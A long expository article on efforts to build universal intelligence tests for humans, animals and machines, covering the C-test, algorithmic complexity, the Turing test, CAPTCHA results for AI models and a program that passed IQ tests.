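# Intelligence tests for any kind of system: the work of Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others

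## What it would mean to measure the intelligence of any system

A universal intelligence test is a test that an examiner could give to any subject and score on a single scale. The subject might be a person, an animal, a program, a robot, a group of agents or some mixture of these. A child's score would have to mean the same thing as the score of a chimpanzee, a chess program or a swarm of robots. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist from the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain, and David Dowe, of Monash University in Melbourne, have worked on how to design such a test since the late 1990s, at first separately and later together.

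The chess program shows why the scores are hard to compare. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The machine-learning theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) distinguishes how well a system does a task from what the system can do or learn to do. He thinks it fair to say that Deep Blue's research team defeated Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer. A score that also covers the child and the chimpanzee has to measure ability, and a win at chess is weak evidence of ability when engineers built the winner only to play chess.

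### The people and the dates

The work began with an attempt to fix the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge, conversing by text, cannot tell it from a human. *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (Dowe and Hajek, 1997; later version February 1998) proposed adding problems of inductive inference, where the subject must find the rule behind some data. One aim was to exclude machines that converse by looking up answers in a gigantic table, so a machine would also need a compressed representation of what it talks about. Monash University lists Minimum Message Length inference among Dowe's research areas. This method also relies on compression, preferring the explanation that gives the shortest encoding of the explanation and the data together.

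Hernández-Orallo independently had a similar idea at about the same time and turned it into the C-test (1998–2000), a set of letter series with calculated complexities. In 2007, Legg and Hutter moved from series to interactive tasks and defined a subject's intelligence as its expected performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight.

The Spanish education and science ministry then funded a joint project, anYnt, from September 2009 to December 2011. According to the project page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the funding scheme accepted 14 of 98 proposals. The team of five included María-Victoria Hernández-Lloreda, a specialist in the methodology of the behavioural sciences at the Universidad Complutense de Madrid. They hoped that science would some day have one practical way to measure higher animals, humans and machines. *Measuring universal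 intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010), published in *Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the theoretical framework. The work drew a good deal of press attention, and Hernández-Orallo called it "a first step" in the release *On the hunt for universal intelligence* (2011).

The programme then widened from one test to a proposed discipline, which Hernandez-Orallo, Dowe and Hernandez-Lloreda (2012) named universal psychometrics in *Measuring Cognitive Abilities of Machines, Humans and Non-Human Animals*. It would measure cognitive abilities across the "machine kingdom", their term for every individual or collective, artificial, biological or hybrid. The journal version is *Universal psychometrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda, 2014). Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds* came out in January 2017, and in its *Preface* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017) he includes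 machine-enhanced humans, artificial swarms and crowd computing platforms among the things to measure. He is now Director of Research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and his home page lists a recent article in *Nature* on general scales for testing AI.

### How examiners test people and animals now

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities and traits, mostly through tests made of many short questions or tasks, called items. Alfred Binet's 1905 test, the first modern one, had 30 items, such as naming parts of the body, comparing weights and counting coins. In John Raven's progressive matrices, each item shows a short sequence of shapes, and the subject picks the shape that best continues it.

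Binet compared each child with others of the same age, and IQ still measures where a person stands in a population. The original IQ was mental age divided by true age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern scores place a person on a bell curve with a mean of 100. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that for machines it is unclear which population to use, since there is no species to average over. Legg and Hutter add that any population of machines would shift with each advance in technology.

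Animals pose a different problem because they can't be told what the task is. Experimenters instead reward the behaviour they want with food and let the animal work out the rest. The results depend on how the test is set up. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses. It is also hard to know whether an animal test measures intelligence. An IQ test for children can at least predict later school results. Legg and Hutter point out that if animals were judged by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

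The Turing test has the opposite fault of fitting only subjects that resemble us. It measures humanness, gives only a pass or a fail, and depends on the judges. At least one judge mistook a person for a machine, explaining that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

In the slides for their paper, Hernández Orallo and Dowe (2010) compare these families of test roughly as follows. "Adaptive" means that the examiner chooses the next task based on the subject's results so far.

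| Test | What the subject needs | Does the subject know it is a test? | Interactive? | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ test | Human language | Yes | Generally not | Generally not |
| Turing test | Human language | In a sense | Yes | Yes |
| Test for young children | Perception and action | No; rewards guide the child | Yes | Frequently not |
| Animal test | Perception and action | No; rewards guide the animal | Yes | Generally not |

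The two lower rows matter most for a universal test. They need no language, and computer scientists had already formalized the same arrangement.

### Rewards in place of instructions

That formal version comes from reinforcement learning, the part of AI that studies how a system learns from reward and punishment. The subject under test, called the agent, acts in a task world called the environment. After each action, the environment returns an observation (what the agent can now perceive) and a reward (a number). The agent's only goal is to collect reward. Nobody explains the task, so the agent has to infer it from the rewards.

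Hernández-Orallo and Dowe illustrate this with a chimpanzee that has three buttons to press and three cells in front of it, one of which holds a ball. The buttons are its possible actions, the position of the ball is the observation, and the reward is 1 (a banana) or 0 (no banana). The game starts with a free banana. After that, pressing the button that matches the ball's cell earns a banana, and pressing any other button earns nothing. After each press the ball moves to a random cell. The examiner looks for the difference in success rate between a chimpanzee that has grasped the rule, which gets a banana every time, and one that always presses the same button, which gets a banana about a third of the time.

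In the field's notation, a history is a string r₁o₁a₁r₂o₂a₂… of rewards, observations and actions. The agent, π, is a function that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history so far. The environment, μ, does the same for each possible next reward and observation. In the chimpanzee's game, μ assigns probability 1 to a banana after a matching press and 0 after any other press.

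The chimpanzee's presses affect the bananas it gets but not where the ball goes next. In a passive environment like this, a subject can do well by spotting the pattern. Planning becomes useful when actions also change the situation. Legg and Hutter's example is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each turn. Climbing earns nothing, but on the next turn the subject slides down and earns sixteen times what it would have earned by resting on that turn. A subject that considers only the next reward will therefore keep resting and never climb.

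This setting suits a universal test because it specifies little about the subject. The function π can stand for an algorithm or for a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. The reward can also take different physical forms. Monash University's *Universal tests of intelligence* suggests money for a human and a banana for a chimpanzee.

Legg and Hutter's indifference to how a system works inside also puts them at odds with Dowe and Hajek, who wanted to exclude the machine that answers from a giant table. Legg and Hutter would accept that machine if it succeeded across a huge range of environments. The disagreement is philosophical and may matter little for practical testing, since a table that covered so many environments would be far too large to build.

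A more immediate drawback of using rewards is that a low score can mean either that the subject cannot solve the task or that it never discovered what the task was. A person who reads the instructions avoids the second problem. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rewards mix the two and that examiners have to interpret the results with care. The setting also excludes some existing tests, such as the Turing test, because they contain no rewards.

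### Measuring how complex a task is

A universal test also needs a way to tell simple tasks from complex ones. Psychologists can call an item hard when few people solve it, but that again ties the scale to a population. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe, Legg and Hutter all take their measure of complexity from algorithmic information theory, which studies the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

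The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a trillion zeros has a very low K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. For a random string of the same length, such as one beginning 111010110000010, the shortest program is about as long as the string itself. The same measure applies to a task once someone has written it as a program.

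The value of K depends on the reference machine, meaning the programming language or computer for which one writes the program. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so the values of K for two machines U and V never differ by more than a constant, which is the same for every object. The constant hardly matters for long objects, but it can matter a great deal for very small ones, and a test would most naturally begin with small tasks.

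The other defect of K is that no procedure can compute it for every object. To be sure of having found the shortest program one would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and some of those run on and on with no general way of telling whether they will ever stop. The usual repair is a variant due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, Kt, which charges for running time as well as length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of p + log(running time of p)], over all programs p that output x.

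With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time adds one bit to a program's total. Suppose that a 20-bit program prints some string in 1,024 steps and a 25-bit program prints it in 16. Their totals are 20 + 10 = 30 and 25 + 4 = 29, so the longer program sets the value of Kt. Because time counts, the search always ends. Once one program has a total of 30, any program that has already run for more than 2³⁰ steps can be ruled out. Time is measured in computation steps, so a faster computer does not make an object simpler. Legg and Hutter also find it intuitive to count time, since few people would call a very short program simple if it took an enormous time to finish.

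Complexity provides a way to weight tasks. There are infinitely many possible tasks, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. The universal distribution gives an object x the weight 2 to the power −K(x), so each extra bit in the shortest program for x halves its weight. An object with a complexity of 10 bits weighs about a thousand times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits.

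This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Ordinary intelligence tests already rely on that rule. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58 for k = 5. The examiner marks 58 wrong only because the formula is more complicated than adding 2 each time.

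The no-free-lunch theorems show that if every possible problem is as likely as its opposite, no method does better than any other on average, so a test that weighted tasks this way would give every subject the same expected score. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo defends favouring simple tasks on the grounds that the problems anyone meets come from physical laws, processes and living creatures, so patternless ones should be rarer. This is a good reason to reject equal weights, but a weaker one for choosing this particular distribution, with its steep halving, since many others also favour regular problems over random ones.

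### The requirements of 2010

With these tools in hand, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set down what a scientific measurement of intelligence should satisfy:

- It must work for any kind of intelligent system, biological or computational, and favour none of them.
- It must follow from computational principles, with precise definitions of environment, action, goal, score and time.
- What it measures must correspond to the most general notion of intelligence.
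- It must be able to score any system that exists now or that anyone builds later, so that one can compare successive generations up to and beyond human ability.
- It must cope with any level of ability and any speed, from inept to brilliant and from very slow to very fast.
- The examiner must be able to stop it at any moment and still get an approximate score, which improves the longer the test runs.

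A test with the last property is an anytime test. The slides also ask that it need no human intervention.

Some of these demands conflict. An examiner who knows nothing about the subject beforehand cannot know what level of difficulty to start at, yet a test that someone may interrupt after five minutes has to find the right level quickly. Excluding language to make the test universal means that the subject must spend part of those five minutes working out what the task is.

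Whether a test meets the third requirement, capturing "the most general notion of intelligence", depends on what one takes intelligence to be. The other requirements, such as being formal or yielding a score when stopped early, can be checked without settling that question. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe take intelligence to be success across many environments. They report a related dispute about the earlier tests, which had treated intelligence as induction and compression. Critics objected that some people whom everyone considers intelligent excel only at particular abilities. Defenders answered that induction already draws on memory and deduction, so a test of induction measures more than it seems to.

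According to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, no test available in 2010 met every requirement on the list, and most met none. IQ tests are not based on a mathematical definition. The C-test is, but its letter series are not interactive. Legg and Hutter's definition is both formal and interactive, but it relies on K and so cannot be computed, and they say themselves that it is not a practical test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe presented their own proposal as "the first general and feasible test of intelligence". This claim rested on the test's design, since their slides still listed experiments on AI agents, humans, animals and children as future work.

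## Which systems need testing, and why the authors expect universal tests to be needed

Requiring a test to work for any system makes sense only if examiners will meet many kinds of system, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect that they will. In the preface to *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo names a dozen new types of "creature", from digital assistants to cyborgs, and the other papers add more.

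### The kinds of subject

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | A program that acts on its own online | A social network account that posts by itself |
| Robot | A machine that senses and acts in the physical world | A robot vacuum cleaner |
| Avatar | The figure that stands for a participant in a virtual world, with a person or a program in control | A character in an online game |
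| Animat | An artificial animal, simulated or robotic | A simulated insect that learns to find food |
| Swarm | Many simple individuals whose joint behaviour is organised although none of them directs it | An ant colony or a group of small drones |
| Enhanced human | A person whose abilities depend partly on a device | Someone using a translation program |
| Hybrid | A subject that combines biological and artificial parts | A program that asks people for help |
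| Collective | Several agents tested as one subject | A platform that splits a job among online workers |

These categories overlap: a swarm is a kind of collective, and an enhanced human is a kind of hybrid. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, count even a person with pen and paper as a hybrid. If so, almost every literate adult is sometimes a hybrid, and a student who takes an exam with a calculator is a different test subject from the same student without one.

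Machines also get help from people. *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes malicious bots that, when given a puzzle meant to block programs, send it to websites where people solve it. It also mentions people who let a bot run their social network account so that they seem to be awake or at work. An examiner who sees only the account can't tell how much of the performance comes from the person. This is common online, because a user's appearance need not match their body, and people and bots take part in similar conditions.

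In June 2026, the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, put bots' share of web traffic at around 56%, according to Thubron (2026), in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic*. The figure overstates how many bots are worth testing, since nobody needs to test the intelligence of a search engine's crawler. But some newer agents compare products and fill out forms for real users, which makes them hard to tell apart from those users.

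All of these, along with people and animals, belong to the machine kingdom, where a machine is anything that responds to its surroundings by a process that a computer could in principle carry out. The anYnt team explained the name to general readers in *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?*, published in The Conversation. Just as comparative psychology, following Darwin, treats *Homo sapiens* as one more species, universal psychometrics, following Turing, would treat it as one more machine.

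The team inferred that a test able to measure any machine accurately would also measure any animal, humans included. They based this on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple abstract computer can carry out any procedure that someone can spell out as definite steps. The inference also requires that what an animal does is computable. Many people accept this, but it doesn't follow from the thesis, which is only about procedures.

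The team also thought the machine kingdom harder to explore than the animal kingdom, because only computability and resources limit how a machine can be designed. In theory a machine could emulate any living or extinct animal, though in 2011 they thought engineers might know how to emulate a sponge and were far from emulating a mammal. They wanted tests because they held that working out a machine's behaviour from its program is impossible or at best intractable, even for someone who knows every line.

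### The argument of 2012

In February 2011 IBM's program Watson had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, responded by challenging AI researchers to measure their systems with IQ tests, and he offered to have a new battery of tests devised for Watson. The reply came from Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*. They agreed that IQ tests were a better guide than quiz shows or the Turing test. Their objection was that psychologists had spent over a century fitting IQ tests to people. Machines, they thought, needed something else, and their reasoning comes down to four premises:

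1. A machine can behave in any way that a program can describe.
2. Machines belong to no species and have no normal population, so there is no average machine to compare one with.
3. An examiner may know nothing about the subject, not even whether it is a person or a machine.
4. A test tuned to one population can lose its meaning outside that population.

They conclude that a test for a wholly unknown subject has to be universal, and that universal tests will become even more necessary as machines approach and then exceed human ability.

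If a machine can do anything computable, a programmer can write one that fails the easy items of a test and gets the hard ones right, so success on hard items doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. Examiners of people rarely worry about this, since someone who can do long division can nearly always add. The argument is hard to dispute as a statement of what is possible, but it is less convincing as a description of the machines that examiners actually meet. People build machines for human purposes, and today's language models learn from much the same human writing, so they may resemble one another far more than two arbitrary programs would.

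Machines have no reference population, and the authors call the notion of an average machine "ridiculous". Without a population, examiners also cannot measure an item's difficulty in the usual way.

They support the fourth premise with evidence from psychology. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*. A test's *g* loading is its correlation with *g*. In people, arithmetic has a relatively low *g* loading and completing a series has a very high one, yet machines can do well at both. Reading distorted letters presumably has a very low loading, since people do it without thinking, but in 2012 it was still a good way to stop a machine. So how well a task indicates intelligence in people is a poor guide to how well it does so in machines. A small program had already reached average IQ scores on several tests, although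 even its creators did not consider it intelligent.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the examiner may know nothing about the subject. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo grant that an examiner with some information about the subject can do better with a customised test. The four premises also don't quite establish that universal tests are needed. They show that a human IQ test is unsafe for an unknown subject, but the examiner could first find out what the subject is and then pick a specialised test. The best reply is that finding out is itself a test of an unknown subject, and a machine capable of any computable behaviour can imitate whatever the examiner looks for at that stage.

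Universal tests should matter more as machines reach human ability. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo considers what happens if examiners keep replacing the IQ items that machines have learned to solve with items that machines still fail. Once machines are better than people at everything the examiners can think of, the examiners can find no more such items, and people can no longer serve as the standard for what is hard.

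Dowe and Hernández-Orallo write that a new generation of intelligence tests for machines will most likely need "several decades" and a great many researchers from many disciplines. This forecast is separate from their claim that universal tests are necessary, and a reader could accept either without the other. Several decades from 2012 means the late 2030s or later, so by their own estimate universal tests could easily be needed before they are ready.

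### The Turing test as a measuring instrument

Hernández-Orallo objects to the Turing test's human bias, its pass-or-fail result and its reliance on judges. He also objects that it does not separate one ability from another, cannot be automated and may take too long to do properly. An unintelligent chatbot can pass it by trickery, and an intelligent being unlike us can fail it, so passing is neither sufficient nor necessary for intelligence. He does not blame Turing, who proposed the imitation game as a philosophical device and never meant it to measure ability up to and beyond the human level.

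Hernández-Orallo's example of how badly such a test can go is a 2014 event at the Royal Society, where a chatbot called Eugene convinced 33% of 30 judges that it was human. The organisers had set the pass mark at 30% and announced a historic first. He thought the result was not much different from what ELIZA, a very simple conversation program from the 1960s, had achieved.

The evidence has changed a great deal since then. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the person 73% of the time. They picked Llama 3.1, given the same instruction, 56% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. They picked ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o, included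 as a baseline, 21%.

These numbers fit the old complaint well. GPT-4o could do many things that ELIZA couldn't, yet the two scored about the same on the test. The 73% is just as odd, because a perfect imitation of a person would win half the time. A machine that wins more often has matched the judges' idea of a person better than the actual person did, and there is no obvious way to read this as an amount of intelligence.

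In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the researchers ran the test in Finnish and predicted in advance that judges would spot the model more often than chance. Across 36 games, 17 final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is so small that judges with a true accuracy of 60% would still do this badly in about one such experiment in five. The researchers add that the figures alone can't show whether the model imitated people well or the judges judged badly. This is a drawback in a test meant to measure the subject's ability, because the score also depends on the judges' ability.

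Speech is harder for machines to fake. In the experiments of *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified recorded dialogues correctly about 73% of the time. Nine AI models averaged about 45% on the same task. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%, and several classified nearly every dialogue as a conversation between two people. Hernández-Orallo considered the need for a human judge a defect of the test, but these experiments still needed one. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) had 17 people and 19 language models talk in mixed groups, with every participant acting as both judge and respondent. Some participants still mistook models for people, but the groups were small, so this is weak evidence of how often that would happen elsewhere.

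### CAPTCHAs and the race with machines

A CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", is a puzzle that an average person solves easily and current computers cannot. Websites use CAPTCHAs to keep programs out of registration forms and comment boxes. Unlike the Turing test, they are quick and need no judge. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo called CAPTCHAs useful but denied that they test intelligence, since they target whatever people currently do better than machines. When machines catch up, somebody has to invent a new puzzle, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo noted that some brilliant people already struggled with the ones in use. They expected Detterman's battery of IQ tests to need similar revision, with the editors making it more elaborate every year.

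Bots can now read the distorted letters in CAPTCHAs. UC Irvine's *New Findings on CAPTCHAs Attract Worldwide Attention* (2023) reported a study in which 1,400 people solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs, and the results suggested that bots now outperformed people. Newer puzzles, where the user drags a slider or clicks on pictures in a given order, restored people's advantage for a time. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) collected 20 types of these puzzles and found that AI agents performed far below human level.

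A year later, Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. Four models transcribed text without error. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6, solved an average of 90% of the plain puzzles, but only 55.5% of those that required clicking icons in order. It averaged 62% on harder versions of five puzzle types.

Song and colleagues then counted a correct answer on eight puzzle types only if the record of clicks and drags was consistent with the intended way of solving the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to about 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71% to 45%, which made it the best model. Such a check may help websites stop bots, but it is harder to interpret as a measure of ability. It also judges whether a drag or click pattern seems plausible, and a subject can solve a puzzle without moving the pointer as people do.

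Evidence on the newest models is only scattered, and it conflicts. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) discusses a transcript of a Claude model so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it. Asked to find the shape that didn't match the others, the model went over the same images repeatedly until the puzzle expired. Schneier had also read unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had cleared all 48 levels of a browser game made of CAPTCHA-like puzzles. One of his readers, who had worked in biology for years, was stuck on level 4, which asks for the squares containing a vegetable.

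Dowe and Hernández-Orallo raised the possibility that a machine could manage very hard tasks and fail an easy one, and the Claude episode is a real case of this. The episode also shows why designers can't keep making CAPTCHAs harder. A CAPTCHA has to let nearly everyone in, so it can't be much harder than what an ordinary person can do in a few seconds.

Website operators are now partly giving up on the question of whether a visitor is human. In April 2026 Google launched a service called Fraud Defense, which still has its CAPTCHA system, reCAPTCHA, at the core. Zhen (2026) explains in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* that site owners can allow or block people and AI agents according to risk scores, the type of automation and the agent's identity. Most visitors should see no puzzle. If the service suspects fraud by an agent, the site can use a QR code,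 which Google calls "AI-resistant", to require a person to step in. Zhen, a product manager at Google, gives no test results for the code.

Cloudflare is working on a related scheme with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify. Sites with good reason to believe a user is a person would issue anonymous tokens, which the user's browser could show to other sites as proof that a person is present or that an agent is acting for one. As Thubron describes it, the question becomes whether a site should welcome the traffic. Nobody has yet settled what would count as good reason to believe a user is a person.

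This development counts against part of the 2012 argument. The authors took the spread of CAPTCHAs as a sign that examiners would increasingly face unknown subjects and would need universal tests for them. Examiners do face unknown subjects online more than ever, but site owners want to know who vouches for a visitor, and few need to know how intelligent it is.

### Does current AI evaluation need universal tests?

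Most AI evaluation in 2026 starts from a known subject. Song and colleagues, for example, knew the name and maker of all eight models they tested, and they chose models that could see a web page and act on it. An evaluator who knows this much can explain the task in words and start at roughly the right level. An evaluator giving a universal test can do neither. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that measurement becomes harder and less efficient the less one knows about the subject. They would keep IQ tests for people and specialised tests for animals, and they would accept customised tests or inspection of the programs for a known series of machines.

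Many evaluators also want to know only something narrow, such as whether an agent can complete a purchase. Hernández-Orallo himself recommends testing specialised systems on the tasks they are for. A sceptic can therefore say that the 2012 argument depends on a case that hardly ever comes up, because the examiner usually either knows what the subject is or, like the owner of a website, isn't interested in its intelligence.

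The strongest reason to expect that universal tests will be needed is that a model's name carries much less information than it seems to. A psychologist who hears that someone is a literate adult can draw on a century of data about literate adults, but nothing comparable comes with a model's name and version number. The next version may have abilities that the last one lacked, and testing is the only way to discover them. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) presents artificial agents as a new form of the problem that comparative psychologists have with animals. Agents can explain and persuade in fluent human language, but their memory, training history and motivation are fundamentally different from those of any organism. The paper proposes evaluating the setting in which people interact with a model as well as the model itself. On that view, the test subject is the model together with its instructions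 and tools, and sometimes its user. Jones and Bergen's 73%, for instance, is the result for GPT-4.5 with a persona instruction.

Hernández-Orallo argues that AI needs tests for every possible system, not only for machines. He writes that "the actual problem for AI is the universal problem", because enhanced humans, machines with human help and collectives of either have made the old divisions between kinds of system useless. Separate specialised tests also can't show an employer whether a machine now does a job better than people do, because that comparison needs a test whose results mean the same thing for both.

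That need is real, but a much less general test would meet it. People and language models can read the same instructions, so a test for both can use language and skip the stage where the subject works out the task from rewards. It would cover only a small part of the machine kingdom, though most of the practical questions now arise there. The part of the 2012 argument about difficulty still applies. If no population of machines stays the same for long, test designers have to know how hard each item is before anyone takes it. Meeting that condition does not make a test usable for a swarm or an animat.

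## Number and letter series as a test: the C-test and the program that passed IQ tests

In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo tried to calculate how hard a question is before anyone answers it. He worked with a familiar kind of IQ question, in which the subject has to continue a series. He called the result the C-test, with C for comprehension.

### How to build an item

Each item in the C-test is a series of letters, and the subject has to supply the next letter. The designer generates the series by running a short program that prints letters. The item's difficulty, k, is the Kt complexity of the series, which combines the length and the running time of the best program for it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe k as basically the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates the series. The designer keeps the series only if no rival explanation of similar complexity fits it.

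The series a, b, d can be continued in more than one reasonable way. These are letters 1, 2 and 4 of the alphabet, so the next letter is h if the number doubles each time, or g if the gap grows by one each time. Both rules are short, so g and h are equally well-reasoned answers, and the designer has to drop the series or lengthen it. A rule also has to fit every letter shown, without exceptions.

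The ban on rival explanations of similar complexity also makes the choice of reference machine matter less. A different machine changes all the complexities somewhat, but it is less likely to reverse the order of two explanations when one is much simpler. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that these conditions minimise both problems without completely solving them.

They reprint three items. The easiest, with k = 9, is a, d, g, j. Each letter is three places after the one before, so the answer is m.

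The item with k = 12 is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which alternates between two series. The letters in odd positions, a, z, y, x, run backwards through a circular alphabet in which z comes before a. The letters in even positions, a, c, e, skip one letter each time. The eighth letter is in an even position, so the answer is g. A program for this series has to keep track of two positions and two step sizes and switch between them, which makes it longer than the program for a, d, g, j.

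The item with k = 14 is c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, and the answer is d. In one rule that gives this answer, the first, fourth and eighth letters are c, d, e, and the rest are a, b, b, c, c, c, d, which is one a, two b's, three c's and the first of four d's.

In *C-tests revisited*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) thinks Kt suits difficulty better than plain Kolmogorov complexity, partly because it is also linked to the work of finding a rule. Levin devised a search procedure that runs all possible programs side by side and gives the shorter ones more time. A program of length l bits gets roughly 2⁻ˡ of the total time. If it needs t steps to print the series, the whole search takes about 2ˡ × t steps, which is 2 to the power l + log t. Each extra bit of Kt therefore doubles the search time. This assumes a searcher with no idea what kind of rule to expect, an assumption that later proved important.

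The score adds up the subject's success at each level of difficulty:

score = the sum, over all levels k, of kᵉ × (the share of items at level k that the subject gets right)

The designer chooses the exponent e. With e = 0 every level counts equally, and with e = 1 an item at level 14 counts twice as much as one at level 7. Suppose one subject solves only the items from k = 7 to k = 10, and another solves only those from k = 11 to k = 14. With e = 0 both score 4, and with e = 1 they score 34 and 50. A single total doesn't show which levels a subject solved, so it helps to look at the success rate at each level.

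### The trial with people

Hernández-Orallo and his co-author Minaya-Collado gave the test to people in 1998, along with some ordinary IQ tests. They used items from k = 7 to k = 14 because they judged items below 7 trivial and items above 14 very hard.

People did worse as k rose, and those who did well on the C-test tended to do well on the IQ tests too. The first result matters more for a universal test, because the designers had calculated k from the series alone, and it gave a fair idea of what people would find hard. But in the three published items the number of letters shown also rises with k, from four to seven to ten, so people may have struggled partly because they had more letters to keep track of.

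The correlation with IQ is weaker evidence than it sounds. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call it strong, but their 2012 paper gives neither a coefficient nor the number of participants, and they concede "the limitations of an amateur experimentation procedure". They also concede that many other difficult tasks correlate with IQ. A vocabulary test probably would too, but it would not be a suitable test for a chimpanzee or a robot.

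From the start, Hernández-Orallo also considered a test of induction alone too limited, and he outlined other abilities that a complete test should cover. Solving a series takes little planning, and the subject has to already know the order of the alphabet. For subjects that could not understand written instructions, he suggested presenting the exercises one at a time and following each guess with the correct answer, or with a reward or penalty. This is close to the interactive setting that Legg and Hutter later adopted.

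### Compression and the Chinese room

Dowe and Hajek's proposal to add induction problems to the Turing test came from the same way of thinking. They wanted to exclude the machine that looks up its answers in a giant table and to answer a famous objection by the philosopher John Searle.

Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules for replying to questions in Chinese. The replies could convince a Chinese speaker outside, yet the person in the room understands none of them. Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding.

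Dowe and Hajek's answer depends on what is in the book. If it lists a reply for every possible question, it compresses nothing, like the giant table. Somebody who understands a subject can store much less, because they can work out the rest from a few principles. Requiring compression would therefore exclude a room whose book is only a list of replies.

Requiring compression doesn't clearly rule out Searle's Chinese room, because the rules in its book could be short and elegant and the person following them would still not know any Chinese. The requirement fully answers Searle only if understanding a subject is the same as having a compressed account of it. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado held a similar view of intelligence, which they described as "the ability of explanatory compression". Someone who shares Searle's intuition is unlikely to accept that view, and no conversation would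 settle the matter.

In practice, an examiner also cannot directly measure how compactly a person stores knowledge. New induction problems can be used instead, because a subject that finds the rule behind unfamiliar data has presumably compressed them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe inductive ability as necessary for intelligence but possibly not sufficient. A student project soon showed how large the gap between inductive ability and intelligence could be.

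### A challenge that a student project had already met in part

In 2011 Detterman challenged Watson to take IQ tests at two levels. At the lower level, the programmers could see in advance what types of test the computer would face. In his view, only a computer that passed the higher level, without that help, "could be said to be truly intelligent". He doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

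Eight years earlier, Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, had described a program that scored near the human average on several IQ tests. It was a third-year undergraduate project that took about a quarter of a semester. The program consisted of about 960 lines of Perl, including blank lines and comments, and a list of 25,143 words.

Sanghi and Dowe had noticed that most IQ questions belong to a small number of types. Their program looked for keywords to identify the type. A question containing "what", "which" or "insert" together with "number" or "series", for instance, was probably a number series. The program then checked the series against the kinds of rule that IQ tests favour:

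- **Constant steps:** 7, 10, 13, 16 continues with 19.
- **Constant multiples:** 3, 6, 12, 24 continues with 48.
- **Mixtures of the two:** in 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, each number is twice the previous one minus 1, so the next is 65.
- **Powers:** squares and cubes.
- **Sums of earlier terms:** 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 continues with 21. In 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, each number is the sum of the last two plus 2, so the next is 32.

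The program used its word list for questions such as wi..nt, where the subject has to find two letters that finish one word and begin another. It tried every possibility in the list. This example has at least three good answers: "se" (wise, sent), "re" (wire, rent) and "de" (wide, dent), so the C-test's rule against close rivals would have excluded it.

The program could not handle directions, comparisons, pictures, odd-one-out questions, codes or matrices of numbers. When it could not attempt a question with n options, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/n of a point, the average score from random guessing. The 2012 paper also lists series with a gap in the middle among the questions the program answered, but in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote that they had not yet implemented these.

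The scores were as follows.

| Test | Program's IQ score | Stated human average |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 | 100 |
| Eysenck, tests 1 to 8 | 107.5, 107.5, 101, 103.25, 107.5, 95, 112.5, 110 | 90–110 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| I.Q. test from Norway | 60 | 100 |

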